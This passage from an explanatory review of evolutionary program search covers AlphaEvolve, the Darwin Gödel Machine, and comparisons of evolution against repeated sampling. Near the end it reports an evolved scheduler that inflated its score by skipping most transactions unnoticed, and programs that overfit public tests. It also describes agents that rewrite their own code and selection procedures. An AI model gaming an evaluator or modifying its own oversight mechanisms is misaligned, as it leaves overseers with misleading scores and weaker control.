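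Prior knowledge is the most reliable help, because the search no longer has to find whatever people supply. Such and colleagues also searched for image classifiers, using human-designed building blocks like convolution and training the networks by backpropagation. They tried just 800 random architectures, and the search took less than one GPU-day. The best one, after long training, had an error rate of 3.84% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. AutoML-Zero's best algorithm had an error rate of about 16% when choosing between two classes. It used less training data, so the comparison is rough, but the gap gives some idea of how much the human-designed parts help.

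Prior knowledge also affects which algorithm a search finds. Finn and Levine compared MAML, which uses gradient descent, with two methods that learn their own learning procedure. All three did about equally well at recognising handwritten characters from one example of each. When the characters were stretched or slanted more than in training, MAML did better. Finn and Levine attribute this to gradient descent, which is a sensible way to learn even on unfamiliar tasks.

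### Program searches after AutoML-Zero

Most later program searches did not start from nothing. *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (2023) still did, and applied the approach to robotics. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) searched only for the optimiser, the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. It found Lion, which uses little memory and works well across different architectures and tasks. Even this narrower space was "infinite and sparse", and optimisers that did well on small test problems often did worse on large ones.

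*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports that the search for Lion started from human-written optimisers and still had to evaluate 30,000 candidates in a single run. The paper left direct program search out of its own experiments. Each evaluation in reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because it usually requires a simulation. Programs also differ in the operations they perform, so it is harder to run many of them together on a GPU than it is to run the candidates in evolution strategies.

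By 2026, systems that searched for machine learning programs relied on much more human knowledge. *MLEvolve* (2026) starts with a library of knowledge about the field and adds a record of what has worked during the search. *RecRSI* (2026), which covers algorithms for recommending products or content, describes a progression from AutoML-Zero's mathematical operations to programs written by language models. A language model is trained on a great deal of human code, so its suggestions are far more likely to work than a random line with a random memory address.

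## Evolving programs with a language model proposing the changes

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system in which a language model proposes the changes to a program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used it to find new algorithms and mathematical constructions. In another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent rewrites its own code. Both systems get good results, but a strong language model can often write a good program without evolution, so finding out what selection adds requires careful experiments.

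### A database, a model and a score

The user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve keeps the scored programs in a database. At each step it picks one program to change and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The language model generates replacements for parts of the first program. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the evaluator on the new program and adds it to the database.

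If AlphaEvolve always picked the best program, its database would soon fill with near-copies. To keep variety, it borrows from two older methods. One sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each, which protects unusual programs much as NEAT's species do. The other splits the population into islands that evolve mostly separately.

A language model reads the program, the problem description and the earlier scores before proposing a change, whereas random mutation ignores what the program does. In one example from the AlphaEvolve paper, the model improves an image classifier by adding layers and replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which its output describes as generally better. AutoML-Zero would have had to add random lines one at a time to build AdamW from basic arithmetic.

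As a result, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, while AutoML-Zero's main searches had time to test trillions. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller language models to edit a single short function and needed millions. Fewer candidates don't always mean less computation, though, since testing a single one can take AlphaEvolve around 100 hours of computing time.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

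The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Adding numbers first can avoid some of them. For example, computing ac, bd and ad + bc takes three multiplications instead of four, because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. In 1969 Volker Strassen used a similar trick to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the trick at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

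AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications either worked only in special number systems or could not be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. With repeated use, the saving compounds. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the method applies at five levels, which multiplies the total by (48/49)^5, a reduction of about 10%.

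AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the multiplication method, rather than evolving the method directly. Such a method corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece. The program searches for these pieces by gradient descent, and its evolution started from a standard version that people had written. The evaluator ran each program from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of pieces it found and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in the pieces to whole or half values, so the final method is exact.

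The improvements took 15 mutations. Among other things, the language model added noise to help the search explore, made the initial values smaller, and penalized numbers far from a multiple of one half. In this case, evolution designed the search that gradient descent carried out.

AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, cutting their total training time by 1%. Google later made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers (Tamulevičius).

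Novikov and colleagues tested several parts of the system by removing them. To remove evolution, they gave the language model the same starting program every time. This worsened results on matrix multiplication and on a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one. Using only a small language model also worsened results on matrix multiplication, the only task they tried it on. They published the results as curves averaged over three runs, without numerical values.

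The test without evolution shows that building on earlier improvements helps, since the model otherwise has to make every change in a single edit. The test does not show that parents have to be chosen by score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. Jeff Clune was one of the paper's senior authors.

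The system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions, and only the code changes. The first agent had one tool for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task the parent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code. The system adds the new agent to the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

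The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the weaker agent, which it has not tried yet.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. The best open-source agent designed by people solved 51% of those tasks using the same language model. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Part of the gain on those 50 tasks therefore came from selecting agents that happened to suit them.

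The team also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always change the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always change the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification: the first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive is a weak test of variety because it also lacks selection by score, continuing from the latest agent even when that agent is worse than the one before. The version that always changes the best agent is a better test of variety alone. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 lower on Polyglot, where 8 points is four tasks. Self-modification made a similar difference.

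One SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each, perhaps partly because they produced fewer working agents to test. Zhang and colleagues argue that the cheaper versions had stopped improving and might never have caught up, but did not test this by spending as much on them as on the full system.

Many of the evolved changes were sensible engineering, such as letting the agent view part of a file or replace a few words without rewriting the whole file. Another change was to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt, so the better agents scored higher partly because they did more work per task.

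The changes found on SWE-bench also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The team concluded that the improvements carry over between models in general, but the Polyglot results don't support this well. The agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained only 1.3 points when run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Researchers have since changed how the search chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This could favour an agent that performs poorly itself but is a good starting point for others.

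### Evolution against repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to evolution is to ask the same model for many independent programs and keep the best. Developers often don't compare their systems with this alternative. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve recommendation and ranking software, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

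Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made the comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with $20 of model use per problem. They used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and two simpler methods. The first sampled independent programs. The second worked in rounds and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. It therefore had inheritance but no selection, apart from keeping the best program at the end. These are the results on four of the problems, where higher is better:

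| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Rounds without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack 26 circles into a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Place points so that the smallest triangle is large | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Fit spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| An inequality about functions | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could explain some of these results. AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres in the third problem, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its instructions.

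The method with rounds matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system in six of ten machine learning competitions, while independent sampling did so in two. Showing the language model earlier programs therefore seems to help on some tasks, even without selection for better ones.

A budget in dollars or tokens also gives a different comparison from a budget in programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that an evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On the same number of tokens, sampling gets about six times as many attempts. The IBM team tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks and divided the best evolved score by the best sampled score:

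| Task | Ratio with equal numbers of programs | Ratio with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest-triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between cloud computers | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting tokens reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Checking the programs led to a larger correction. One evolved scheduler seemed five times as good as anything from sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had not detected the omission. The table leaves out such programs.

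Oved and colleagues may be too harsh in concluding that evolution's advantage largely disappears outside the triangle problem. A lead of 4% is large in circle packing, where AlphaEvolve set a record by raising the previous best by less than 0.1%. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out, when evolution was still improving and sampling had mostly levelled off. Oved's team therefore calls its figures lower bounds on evolution's advantage.

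The result of such a comparison also depends on how a team divides its budget. In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same researchers varied the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the system that looked worst with a single run was best with forty.

Other experiments favour evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs for managing mobile networks and gave each method 64 attempts. Independent prompting gained little after its first few programs, while evolution kept improving. However, the methods were matched on the number of programs, not tokens. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of parents matters too. Its system learns which ideas tend to appear in good and bad programs and uses this to pick parents.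 It beat both choosing parents at random and always choosing the best program, mostly by learning which ideas to avoid.

Selection can also be useful without a population. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that keeps only the current best program and prompts a model to improve it. The paper reports that the script broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

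### How much of each run is evolution

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four systems. The final program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, and most of the other attempts were dead ends. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

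Higher scores did not always mean better programs. For the programming contest problems in the study, the team also had the private tests that the contest used for its final ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

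### A learned part of a universal space

The set of all Python programs is a universal search space, but these systems need to try only thousands of candidates because they never search most of it. According to Leleu and colleagues, the language model restricts the search to a learned subset of plausible programs. The model learned that subset through gradient descent on human text and code.

Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, compared a language model with random mutation. They evolved programs that generate artificial training data for a small transformer, which then learned from real text or code. To score a program, they trained the transformer on the program's output and used perplexity to measure how well it then predicted real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

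The language model wrote the first program, and the search then ran for nine more rounds. When the language model also wrote the later changes, perplexity ended 0.155 lower on average than with the first program. Random changes achieved only about a tenth of that improvement, but they could only remove, duplicate or reweight existing rules, so a richer set of random mutations that could also write new rules might do better. The experiment also didn't compare the search with the best of many independent programs.

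The success of such systems is therefore weak evidence about what blind evolution could do, even though blind mutation was enough in nature. The learned subset may also leave out algorithms unlike anything people have written. New discoveries are still possible, since a new combination of familiar programming techniques led to the 48-multiplication method, which people had not found.

People also still define the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the definition matters, using a problem where lower scores are better. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three methods they tested reached the same value. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement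 about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. They call the current systems a "confined form of open-endedness", because the systems don't change the parts of the setup that matter most.

The language model's weights also usually stay fixed, so a long search does not make the model better at proposing changes. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with one exception, TTT-Discover, which adapts the weights to the problem. Another exception, ThetaEvolve, adapts them with reinforcement learning during the search.

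The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. Zhang and colleagues also imagined agents that would rewrite their own training code and train a new language model, but left this for future work because of the computation it would take.
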